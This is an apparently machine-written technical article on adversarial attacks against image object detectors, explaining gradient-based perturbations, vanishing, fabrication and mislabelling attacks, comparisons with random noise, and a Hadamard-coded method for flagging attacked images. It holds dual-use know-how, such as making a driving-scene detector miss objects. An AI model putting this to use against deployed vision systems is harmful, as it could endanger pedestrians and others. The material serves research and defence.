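# Adversarial robustness of object detectors under white-box and feature-targeted attacks

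## How object detectors work and what an attack on them is

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, with a rectangle around each object and a class name such as "person" or "stop sign". Autonomous vehicles, surveillance systems and industrial inspection rely on detectors. An attack makes small, calculated changes to the pixels that can cause a detector to miss an object, report one that is not there or give an object the wrong class. The changed image often looks the same to a person. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a detector's output stays correct under such changes. Researchers study it by building attacks, measuring how much they reduce accuracy and testing whether defences limit the loss.

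*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the output for one object as a class label and four numbers for the box (a corner or centre point, a height and a width). Many detectors also output a confidence score for every class and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a detector produces many candidate boxes and then reduces them to the few that a user sees. A threshold removes boxes with low confidence, and then non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes every box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one.

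Most detectors have roughly the same parts, which *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as a backbone, a neck and two heads. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and parts of objects. The neck combines maps of different resolutions. A classification head then predicts each object's class, and a regression head predicts its bounding box. Detectors differ mainly in how they generate candidate objects.

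### One image through several detectors

Take a street photograph that shows a person, a car and a stop sign.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015) introduced a detector that works in two stages. For a 1000 × 600 pixel image, the last layer of the backbone produces a map of about 60 × 40 positions. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three aspect ratios, for a total of roughly 20,000. A small region proposal network slides over the map and outputs an objectness score and four box corrections for each anchor. NMS reduces these to about 2,000 proposals, and at most 300 of the highest-scoring ones go on to the second stage. That stage uses the features inside each proposal to assign a class and adjust the box again. An object therefore gets a class score only if a proposal for it ranks high enough in objectness.

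One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) resizes the photograph to 300 × 300 pixels and passes it through the network once. Six feature maps of decreasing resolution each have four or six "default boxes" per position, 8,732 in total, and the network outputs a score per class and four offsets for each box. The finer the map, the smaller the objects it is used to detect. One of the classes is "background", which replaces a separate objectness score.

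The first YOLO detector needed far fewer boxes. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and made the cell containing an object's centre responsible for that object. Each cell outputs two boxes of five numbers (position, size and a confidence) and one set of 20 class probabilities, which gives 30 values per cell and 98 boxes per image. The confidence is the probability that an object is present, multiplied by how well the box fits it. NMS mattered less here, adding only 2 to 3 points of accuracy. Some of the many later YOLO versions, such as YOLOv4, brought anchors back.

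A transformer detector uses neither anchors nor NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, the first widely known version. A convolutional backbone still produces the feature map. A transformer encoder then uses attention to update each position of the map with a weighted sum over all the others. The decoder starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, of which DETR has 100. Each query gathers information from the encoded image and from the other queries, then produces either a class and a box or the label "no object". *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes the queries as slots to fill and notes that their number limits how many objects the model can detect at once. For the street photograph, three of the 100 queries should produce objects and the rest should produce "no object".

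DETR does not need NMS because of how Carion and colleagues train it. For each training image, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing between slots and real objects, and every unpaired slot is trained to predict "no object". Two slots that predict the same car cannot both be paired with it, so training discourages duplicates. Carion and colleagues tested this by running ordinary NMS on the output of each decoder layer. NMS helped after the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information, but slightly lowered accuracy after the last layers, where it deleted correct boxes. Hungarian matching remains standard in this family of detectors in 2026. *Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) still treats it as the bottleneck and proposes a training scheme that learns the pairing instead.

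### The training loss

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For detectors it is a weighted sum of three terms:

L = L_cls + L_obj + L_box

In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the loss, the classification term is a cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The objectness term is −p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂), where p is 1 if the box contains an object and 0 if not, and p̂ is the network's objectness score. For a box that contains an object, this term is about 0.11 when the score is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the score is 0.1. The box term is the sum of the squared errors in position and size.

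The loss terms differ between detectors. Faster R-CNN labels an anchor positive if its overlap with a real object is above 0.7, or is the highest of any anchor for that object, and negative if its overlap with every real object is below 0.3. Only positive anchors contribute to the box term. YOLO uses squared errors throughout. It multiplies the box term by 5 and the confidence term of empty boxes by 0.5, because most cells contain no object and would otherwise dominate the loss. In SSD and DETR, a "background" or "no object" class replaces the objectness term.

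All of these losses have a gradient. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The same calculation, extended back to the input image, gives the change in the loss for each pixel, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels instead.

### Overlap, average precision and mAP

Measuring the damage from an attack requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and real boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the stop sign fills a square of 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the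 box counts as a false alarm and the sign as missed.

Average precision (AP) then summarises one class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Suppose a tiny test set contains four people and the detector reports five boxes of class "person", here in order of score:

| Rank | Score | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
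|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the mean precision over equally spaced levels of recall. With four levels (0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00), the precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0. The last is 0 because the detector never finds the fourth person. The AP is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. Real benchmarks use more levels, but the arithmetic is the same. If an attack pushes the two highest-confidence boxes below the confidence threshold, the remaining boxes are a false one, a correct one and another false one, in that order. The AP then drops by about four fifths, to 0.5 / 4, or about 0.13.

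Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes. If the class "car" has an AP of 0.49 and a second class has 0.69, their mAP is 0.59. COCO, the usual benchmark, is a large collection of everyday photographs. Its score also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. Papers name these quantities differently, so two figures labelled "mAP" may not measure the same thing.

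Detectors with the same mAP can perform differently on large and small objects. On COCO, the basic DETR and a Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues had strengthened for the comparison both scored 42.0. But DETR scored 61.1 on large objects and 20.5 on small ones, while the Faster R-CNN scored 53.4 and 26.6. Similarly, an attack may reduce accuracy more for some object sizes than for others, and the overall drop in mAP would not show this.

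### Perturbations, budgets and gradient steps

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x that makes the detector's output on x′ = x + δ wrong. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, since without a limit an attacker could trivially succeed by painting the image black. Most work on detectors measures this size with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8. Other norms measure the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0).

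The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for image classifiers:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y; θ))

Here y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget ε, whichever raises the loss. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates the argument for using only the sign. If the model were linear with weights w, a perturbation δ would change its output by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. With each δᵢ capped at ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε with the sign of its weight. For weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and a budget of 8, the best change is +8, −8, +8, and the output rises by 6.4. Even a small colour image of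 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so tiny contributions of the same sign can add up to a large change.

Detectors are not linear, though, and the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ L(x′ₜ, y; θ)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Chow and colleagues use this step against detectors, with the full detection loss as L. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output substitutes that output for y and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes the search for the worst perturbation part of training. An inner loop maximises the loss over perturbations, and an outer loop adjusts the weights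 to minimise that maximum.

One step on four pixel values shows the mechanics. The budget is 8, the step size is 3, and two steps have already happened.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 | 252 |
| Value after two steps | 126 | 64 | 194 | 255 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.03 | −0.40 | −0.002 | +0.01 |
| After adding 3 × sign | 129 | 61 | 191 | 258 |
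| After clipping to the budget | 128 | 61 | 192 | 258 |
| After clipping to 0–255 | 128 | 61 | 192 | 255 |

The step size is the same for pixels B and C, even though B's gradient is 200 times as steep. A and C have now reached the limit of their budget, so they can only stay there or move back toward their starting values. B moved up in one earlier step and down in the next, so it is still near its starting value. FGSM can't produce this result because it takes a single large step. D stops at 255, the maximum brightness.

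The extra steps take time. According to an evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite, several iterative attacks on detectors took from one to more than ten minutes per image, while an attack that trains a separate network to generate the perturbation needed at most 0.05 seconds per image after training. Speed matters to an attacker who has to alter a live video stream, but it may not matter to one who prepares images in advance.

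### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in both formulas requires access to the network. An attack computed with full access to the network's structure, weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that a white-box attacker knows the training procedure and data. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of this, for example the architecture of a defence but not its weights, and typically achieves less. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the inside of the network, but may still be able to send in images and read the boxes and scores it returns. The attacker may also compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it works on the real one, which is called transfer when it succeeds.

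These levels overlap. Many detectors use the same few backbones, and Liang and colleagues point out that this lets an attacker reuse a perturbation made for one detector against another without any access to the target. An attacker who correctly guesses the backbone has something close to grey-box knowledge. Transfer between detectors of different design is harder, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because separately trained models may rely on different features.

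### What the attacker wants

A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attack on it can only change that answer. A detector can fail in more ways.

A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects, a fabrication attack makes it report objects that don't exist, and a mislabelling attack changes the predicted classes but leaves the boxes in place. In one mislabelling example by Chow and colleagues, a stop sign is labelled an umbrella while the car beside it keeps its correct label. Other attacks only push the output away from the truth, and any mixture of errors counts as success. The goal determines which loss terms the attacker uses and the sign of each.

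An attack can also aim to slow the detector down, whether or not the final boxes are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that fabricates large numbers of boxes to overload NMS. The timings for SSD suggest why this can work. In the 300-pixel version, NMS took only about 1.7 milliseconds per image because a confidence threshold of 0.01 had already removed most of the 8,732 boxes. A perturbation that raises thousands of them above the threshold gives NMS many more boxes to process. DETR has no NMS and always outputs the same number of predictions, so this attack should not slow it down.

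### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

Attacks on detectors can use the same signed gradient step as attacks on classifiers, but they need a different loss, and the perturbation must change more outputs together. Chow and colleagues argue that detectors are harder to attack because they localise and classify many objects at once. They also conclude that attack techniques for classifiers do not apply to detectors, which goes too far because their own attack uses this step.

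During training, SSD matches each object to every default box that overlaps it by more than 0.5, so the trained network gives high scores to several boxes around the same person. Faster R-CNN likewise assigns many anchors to one object. NMS then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others. If an attack suppresses only that box, NMS keeps the second best instead, and the person is still detected. To make the person vanish, a single perturbation has to suppress every box that could take over, all within its budget, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one prediction.

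The redundancy protects much more against attacks that make objects vanish than against attacks that fabricate them. It helps the attacker with fabrication, because one false box out of 8,732 is enough for an error. DETR has less redundancy because its training allows only one slot per object, though that alone does not show whether it is easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which, among the older designs, two-stage detectors resisted attack better than one-stage ones. They relay the explanation that each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller part of the image than in YOLOv4, so a local disturbance affects fewer features.

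## Optimised perturbations compared with random noise

A detector that fails when the pixels of its input image change by a few brightness levels may be vulnerable to any disturbance of that size, or only to the particular pattern the attacker computed. Testing the detector with random noise of the same size helps distinguish the two cases. This matters in practice because every camera adds some noise to its images, while an optimised pattern requires an attacker and usually a network to compute it on.

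### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presented Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks on detectors. DAG treats detection in Faster R-CNN as many separate classifications, one per region proposal, and searches for a single perturbation that makes all of them wrong.

DAG first selects the proposals to attack, keeping those that have an IoU above 0.1 with the nearest real object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. Both thresholds are low, so the set includes many boxes that cover an object only loosely, but it still excludes proposals on the background.

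DAG then assigns a wrong label to each remaining proposal. For every image, it draws a random permutation of the class list in which no class maps to itself, so in a street scene all cars might become sheep and all people sofas. Overlapping proposals for one car therefore share a target, and the attack does not pull them toward different classes.

The loss adds up one difference per proposal:

L = Σₙ [ f_correct(x, tₙ) − f_wrong(x, tₙ) ]

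Here tₙ is the n-th proposal, and the two f terms are the network's raw scores for the correct class and the assigned wrong class, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A proposal that scores 9 for "car" and 2 for "sheep" contributes 7 to L. If the attack changes the scores to 3 and 6, the proposal contributes −3, and "sheep" now scores higher than "car". DAG lowers L by gradient descent on the pixels. The loss has no term for box position or objectness.

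At every iteration, DAG checks which proposals the network still classifies correctly and sums the gradients of those alone. It then rescales the sum r:

r′ = (0.5 / max|r|) · r

DAG moves the pixel value with the steepest gradient by 0.5 brightness levels and all others by proportionally less. In the previous section's example, pixel B's gradient was 200 times as steep as C's, so DAG would move B by 0.5 and C by 0.0025, whereas PGD moved both by 3.

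DAG stops when no proposal keeps its correct class, or after 150 iterations. It has no perturbation budget, so the size of the perturbation depends on how soon the attack stops. For the two Faster R-CNN networks whose convergence Xie and colleagues plotted, it took 47 and 41 iterations on average, and fewer than 1% of images reached the iteration limit without success.

Xie and colleagues report tiny perturbations, with a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.0015 to 0.0027 of the full range, counted over the three colour channels together. Each channel value therefore changes by about 0.2 to 0.4 of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round many of these changes away. Xie and colleagues found that cutting values off at 0 and 255 weakened the attack only slightly, but they do not report a test with rounding.

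In a two-stage detector, the region proposal network also processes the perturbed image and produces new proposals, which the second stage may classify correctly even if the attack caused it to misclassify all the original ones. DAG therefore attacks many more boxes. NMS normally deletes a proposal that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than 0.70. DAG raises this threshold to 0.90, which increases the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Almost any new box then lies within a few pixels of one the attack has already covered, so it tends to be misclassified too. Xie and colleagues found that denser proposals reduced mAP further but required more iterations.

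Attacking more outputs helps only up to a point. In *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022) ran RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with about 8 million output values, on one photograph and found that 99.98% of the values were at or below 0.05. They argue that attacking all outputs wastes computation and that gradients from different outputs can cancel each other at the same pixel. DAG avoids some of this waste by dropping low-scoring proposals at the start and others once they are misclassified.

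### The same perturbation, shuffled

As a control, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each finished perturbation, added the result to the original image and measured mAP again, averaging over three shuffles. Shuffling only rearranges the perturbation's values, so its largest change and Euclidean length stay the same.

The tests used four versions of Faster R-CNN and the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 object classes. Two versions used ZFNet as the backbone and two used the larger VGG-16. In each pair, one version was trained on the 2007 images alone and the other on the 2007 and 2012 images.

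| Backbone and training data | Clean mAP | Attacked | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The attack lowered every network's accuracy by at least 55 points, while the shuffled perturbation lowered it by less than half a point, so the size of the perturbation accounts for almost none of the loss. In both pairs, the network trained on more data was more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack.

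A shuffled perturbation is not quite random noise, because whole rows and columns move together and the mixture of a few large values and many small ones doesn't change. A stronger objection to the comparison is that shuffling also moves the perturbation off the objects. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by adding the perturbations for the first ZFNet detector, intact and in the right place, to the same images and testing other detectors on them. mAP fell only from 69.14 to 66.01 on the VGG-16 detector with the same training data, but from 61.07 to 22.15 on the second ZFNet detector. The pattern therefore has to fit the network as well as the image. Xie and colleagues suggest that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, meaning that they are at right angles to each other in the space of all pixel values.

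### Why direction matters

The effect appears even in the linear model of the previous section, whose score w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. With four pixels weighted 1, −1, 1 and −1, the perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8 raises the score by 32. Swapping the two middle values gives a perturbation with the same four numbers that leaves the score unchanged.

With a budget of ε, the best perturbation follows the sign of each weight, as before, and shifts the score by

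ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where d is the number of pixel values. If a coin toss decides each sign instead, positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Their average is zero and their variances add up, so the typical shift is the square root of the summed variances:

ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

This is ε times the Euclidean length of w, and half of the time the shift favours the correct answer.

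With few inputs, aligned and random perturbations shift the score by similar amounts. For the three weights of the previous section (0.5, −0.2 and 0.1) and a budget of 8, the aligned perturbation shifts it by 6.4 and random signs by about 4.4. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. If all d weights have the same size a and the budget is ε, the aligned shift is εda and the random one εa√d, a ratio of √d. For a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, which has 1,228,800 values, that ratio would be about 1,100.

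If each weight has magnitude 0.00001 and the budget is 8 pixel levels, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by about 98, while random-sign noise shifts it by about 0.09. To match the attack, the noise would have to change every pixel by almost 8,900 levels, but the maximum pixel value is 255.

### Where real networks depart from this

The factor of 1,100 is a best case for the attacker, since it assumes that all pixels count equally. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, proved that for noise with a per-pixel limit, the relevant factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants. For weights w in a random direction, this factor approaches 0.8√d, or about 880 for the same image. If a single input carries all the weight, the factor is 1, because the attacker has nothing to coordinate. For a detector's score for one box, the factor is probably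 between these two values. If the score depended only on a region of 100 × 200 pixels, with 60,000 values, the factor could not exceed about 245.

Real networks are also nonlinear, so the best direction for a perturbation depends on the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to noise from robustness to attacks for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers such as deep networks. If the decision boundary (the set of images for which two classes tie) is nearly flat around an image, the network behaves much like a linear classifier near that image, and random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the class.

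The theorem measures flatness by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. Balls of any size fit against a flat boundary, but only small ones fit against a strongly curved boundary. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius this largest ball has at any point along the boundary. The theorem holds only if this smallest radius is many times the distance from the image to the boundary, and the required multiple grows with the number of pixels.

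The theory also covers an attacker who can search freely only within m randomly chosen directions of the d-dimensional input space. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without this restriction. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still be far more harmful than noise.

This prediction held up well when Fawzi and colleagues tested it on three classifiers: LeNet, a small early network, and two VGG networks. For search spaces from a quarter down to a hundredth of all directions, the measured factor exceeded the predicted one by at most 10% on average. Pure noise is a harder case for the theorem because it has only one direction. Their rough curvature estimates met the theorem's condition for search spaces containing a thousandth of all directions, which is still more than a hundred directions in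 these networks. The full factor, about 400 for the VGG networks, therefore has less evidence behind it than the factor of 10. They did show one example in which random noise strong enough to change an image's label from cauliflower to artichoke was plainly visible, while the optimised perturbation was not.

None of these three papers tests a detector, for which the gap between optimised perturbations and random noise should be narrower. An attacker has to push many boxes across their decision boundaries with one perturbation, so the perturbation cannot be ideal for each box. Noise can lower mAP just by making the detector miss objects that it barely found without noise. Noise should therefore reduce a detector's accuracy somewhat long before it reaches several hundred times the strength of a successful attack.

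### Attacks and noise at equal strength

The shuffling control used perturbations of only one size, so it could not show the size at which noise begins to matter. In June 2026, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues varied the strength in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*. They applied four attacks and two random disturbances to a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The attacks, which each take ten steps, are versions of PGD that Chow and colleagues designed for detectors. One aims only to raise the loss, and the others aim at vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling.

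The disturbances were Gaussian noise, which changes every value by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white. Görnhardt and colleagues defined strength as the root-mean-square change over all pixel values and used seven strengths from 0.25 to 16. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, so these strengths must be in units of 1/255, or one brightness level.

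This measure does not put noise at a disadvantage. PGD at strength 4 changes no value by more than 4, while Gaussian noise of the same strength changes about a third of the values by more than 4. On a mid-grey image, salt-and-pepper noise concentrates the same total in about one pixel in a thousand at strength 4, and about one in 64 at strength 16.

On BDD100K, all four attacks lowered AP further with each increase in strength, with fabrication slightly less damaging than the rest. Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise had no effect on AP up to strength 4 and only a slight one beyond it. The contrast was clearer on PASCAL VOC, where the attacks caused substantial losses at strengths up to 2 and brought AP close to zero from strength 4 upward. The noise had no effect up to strength 2 and began to lower AP at 4, salt-and-pepper more than Gaussian.

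DAG's perturbations had a strength of about 0.2 to 0.4 brightness levels and destroyed nearly all detections. Noise began to harm the 2026 detector on PASCAL VOC at 4 levels, far below the several hundred that would be a thousand times DAG's strength. This fits the expectation that noise removes the weakest detections first, although the noise figure marks only the first loss of accuracy, not a near-total loss like DAG's. The comparison is rough, since the networks and the AP definitions both differ, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that differences in detectors, datasets and metrics make published attack results hard to compare. Within each study, the gap between attack and noise is large enough that such details hardly matter.

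### Hadamard-coded outputs

The main purpose of the 2026 study was to recognise attacked images. An ordinary detector has one output per class and trains toward 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Görnhardt and colleagues replaced this with a Hadamard code, in which every class has a codeword of zeros and ones and any two codewords differ in exactly half of their positions. The length of the codewords is a power of two and at least the number of classes. With four classes, the code could be:

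| Class | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No object | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each position. The number at position 2 is the probability of "car or truck", the number at position 3 is the probability of "car or person", and the number at position 4 is the probability of "car or no object". The network predicts these numbers separately, so they can be inconsistent.

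Suppose the output for one box is (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). This exactly matches a probability of 0.85 for "car" and 0.05 for each other class. If the output is instead (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the second position rules out "car" and "truck", the third rules out "car" and "person", and the fourth rules out "car" and "no object", so no class is left.

The decoder turns such a contradiction into a number. It first rescales each output from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and replaces each 0 in the codewords with −1. For each class, it multiplies the output and the codeword position by position and averages the products. The contradictory output gives −0.35 for "car" and 0.45 for each of the other three classes. A probability cannot be negative, so the decoder replaces these values with the nearest valid set of probabilities, which is 0 for "car" and one third for each other class. The differences between the two sets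 form an error vector, whose absolute values sum to 0.70, compared with 0 for the consistent output.

Averaging this sum over all objects is the simplest way to flag an image, but it would raise false alarms on clean images full of distant, blurry cars, because uncertain predictions produce larger errors even without an attack. In the version that worked best for Faster R-CNN, a small additional network estimates how large the error should be from the highest class probability and how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. The method flags an image if its errors deviate from this estimate by an unusual amount. The additional network trains only on clean images, and the method needs just one pass through the detector.

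The results below are AuROC values for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. AuROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Strength 0.25 | Strength 16 | All strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 51.2 | 98.4 | 78.6 |
| Fabrication | 55.4 | 98.8 | 83.0 |
| Vanishing | 51.1 | 69.6 | 57.1 |
| Mislabelling | 49.7 | 97.4 | 75.4 |
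| Gaussian noise | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50.0 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

The method recognises strong attacks of three kinds almost perfectly but hardly recognises the weakest ones. It does not recognise noise, which is not a problem at low strengths because noise up to strength 4 does not affect the detections. At strength 16, however, noise reduces accuracy somewhat, and the method's score for Gaussian noise is still at chance level. Contradictory outputs therefore seem to indicate optimised perturbations more than damaged images.

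The method misses most vanishing attacks. When the threshold is set so that 5% of clean images raise a false alarm, it flags 62.3% of fabrication images but only 1.9% of vanishing images, a lower rate than for clean images. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that a successful vanishing attack makes the network confidently classify the boxes as background, so few contradictions remain. For a vehicle, missing a pedestrian is probably the worst of these errors, and the method catches it least often.

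The coded detector is almost as accurate as the ordinary one on clean images, with an AP of 32.3 against 32.8. Its advantage in flagging varies with the dataset. Across all attacks, disturbances and strengths, it reached an AuROC of 74.4% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 61.2% for checking the highest class probability of an ordinary detector. The figures were 65.0% and 60.5% on BDD100K, and 64.2% and 62.5% on COCO, which has 80 classes. On COCO, the probability check was better against every attack except vanishing.

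The Hadamard code accounts for only part of the gain. In a test on image segmentation, Görnhardt and colleagues kept one output per class but let the outputs contradict each other, and measured the error in the same way. This raised the AuROC from 72.5% to 76.9%, and the Hadamard code added another 3.5 points.

All four attacks targeted only the detections. Görnhardt and colleagues report no adaptive attack that also tries to keep the error vector small, although they note that every step of the decoding is differentiable. An attacker with full access could therefore add the error to the loss and reduce the error with the same gradient steps. The AuROC values therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the flagging method or ignores it.

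## Attacks on the separate outputs of a detector

An attacker with full access to a detector can aim a perturbation at only its objectness scores, its class scores or its box coordinates. The choice affects what kind of error results, how much accuracy the detector loses and, in some designs, how long it takes to process an image.

### One update rule for four goals

Chow and colleagues call their family of attacks TOG, short for "targeted objectness gradient". The attacks all use PGD steps, but they differ in the loss, in the output treated as correct, and in whether the steps raise or lower the loss.

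| Goal | Loss | Output treated as correct | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | all three terms | the true boxes and labels | raise the loss |
| Vanishing | objectness only | an empty list | lower the loss |
| Fabrication | objectness only | an empty list | raise the loss |
| Mislabelling | all three terms | the true boxes with new labels | lower the loss |

Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same formula with opposite signs. If the correct output is an empty list, the objectness loss of one box is −log(1 − p̂), where p̂ is its objectness score. Vanishing attacks lower this loss to push all scores toward 0, and fabrication attacks raise it to push them toward 1. An attacker can run either one without knowing what the image shows.

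YOLOv3 computes p̂ by passing a raw score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score is then p̂. Other things being equal, a box with p̂ = 0.9 contributes 90 times as much to the gradient as an empty box with p̂ = 0.01. A vanishing attack therefore acts mainly on detected objects automatically, whereas DAG has to select its proposals first.

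The mislabelling attack keeps the true boxes in its target, so it also optimizes for keeping each box in place while the label changes. Chow and colleagues tried two choices of wrong label: the wrong class the detector scored highest ("likely") and the one it scored lowest ("unlikely"). They ran ten steps with a budget of about 8/255 on the PASCAL VOC test images. The table gives the mAP.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, likely | Mislabelling, unlikely |
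|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, 300 pixels | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, 512 pixels | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

The vanishing attack leaves more accuracy on the two SSD detectors than on the others, possibly because it has to act through the background class in SSD. Both SSD detectors are still useless after the attack.

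Since mAP is near zero in every attacked column, it can't be used to tell whether an attack achieved its particular goal. Chow and colleagues therefore also counted the boxes the detectors reported. Vanishing attacks reduced the number at every confidence threshold, fabrication attacks raised it sharply, and mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged. When the target was the unlikely label, almost every object received a wrong label, but fewer than 80% received the one the attacker had chosen.

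The untargeted attack gives no such control. On Faster R-CNN, it made the detector miss two cats in one photograph but report false objects in three others. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy, but one who wants the detector to miss a particular pedestrian has to know which output to suppress.

### Which loss term does the damage

Attacking each loss term alone shows how much it contributes, which raising all three together does not. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, did this for YOLOv4, using one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD with a step size of 1. The road images came from KITTI, with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian, and COCO_traffic, a subset of COCO with eight classes such as bus and traffic light. The table gives the points of mAP lost at a budget of 8/255. Clean mAP was 66.10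 on COCO_traffic and 80.10 on KITTI.

| Term attacked | COCO_traffic, 1 step | COCO_traffic, 10 steps | KITTI, 1 step | KITTI, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3.30 | 3.24 | 10.44 | 10.66 |
| Class | 3.22 | 3.58 | 9.65 | 9.59 |
| Objectness | 12.45 | 47.08 | 27.31 | 55.83 |
| All three | 12.33 | 46.88 | 22.04 | 55.48 |

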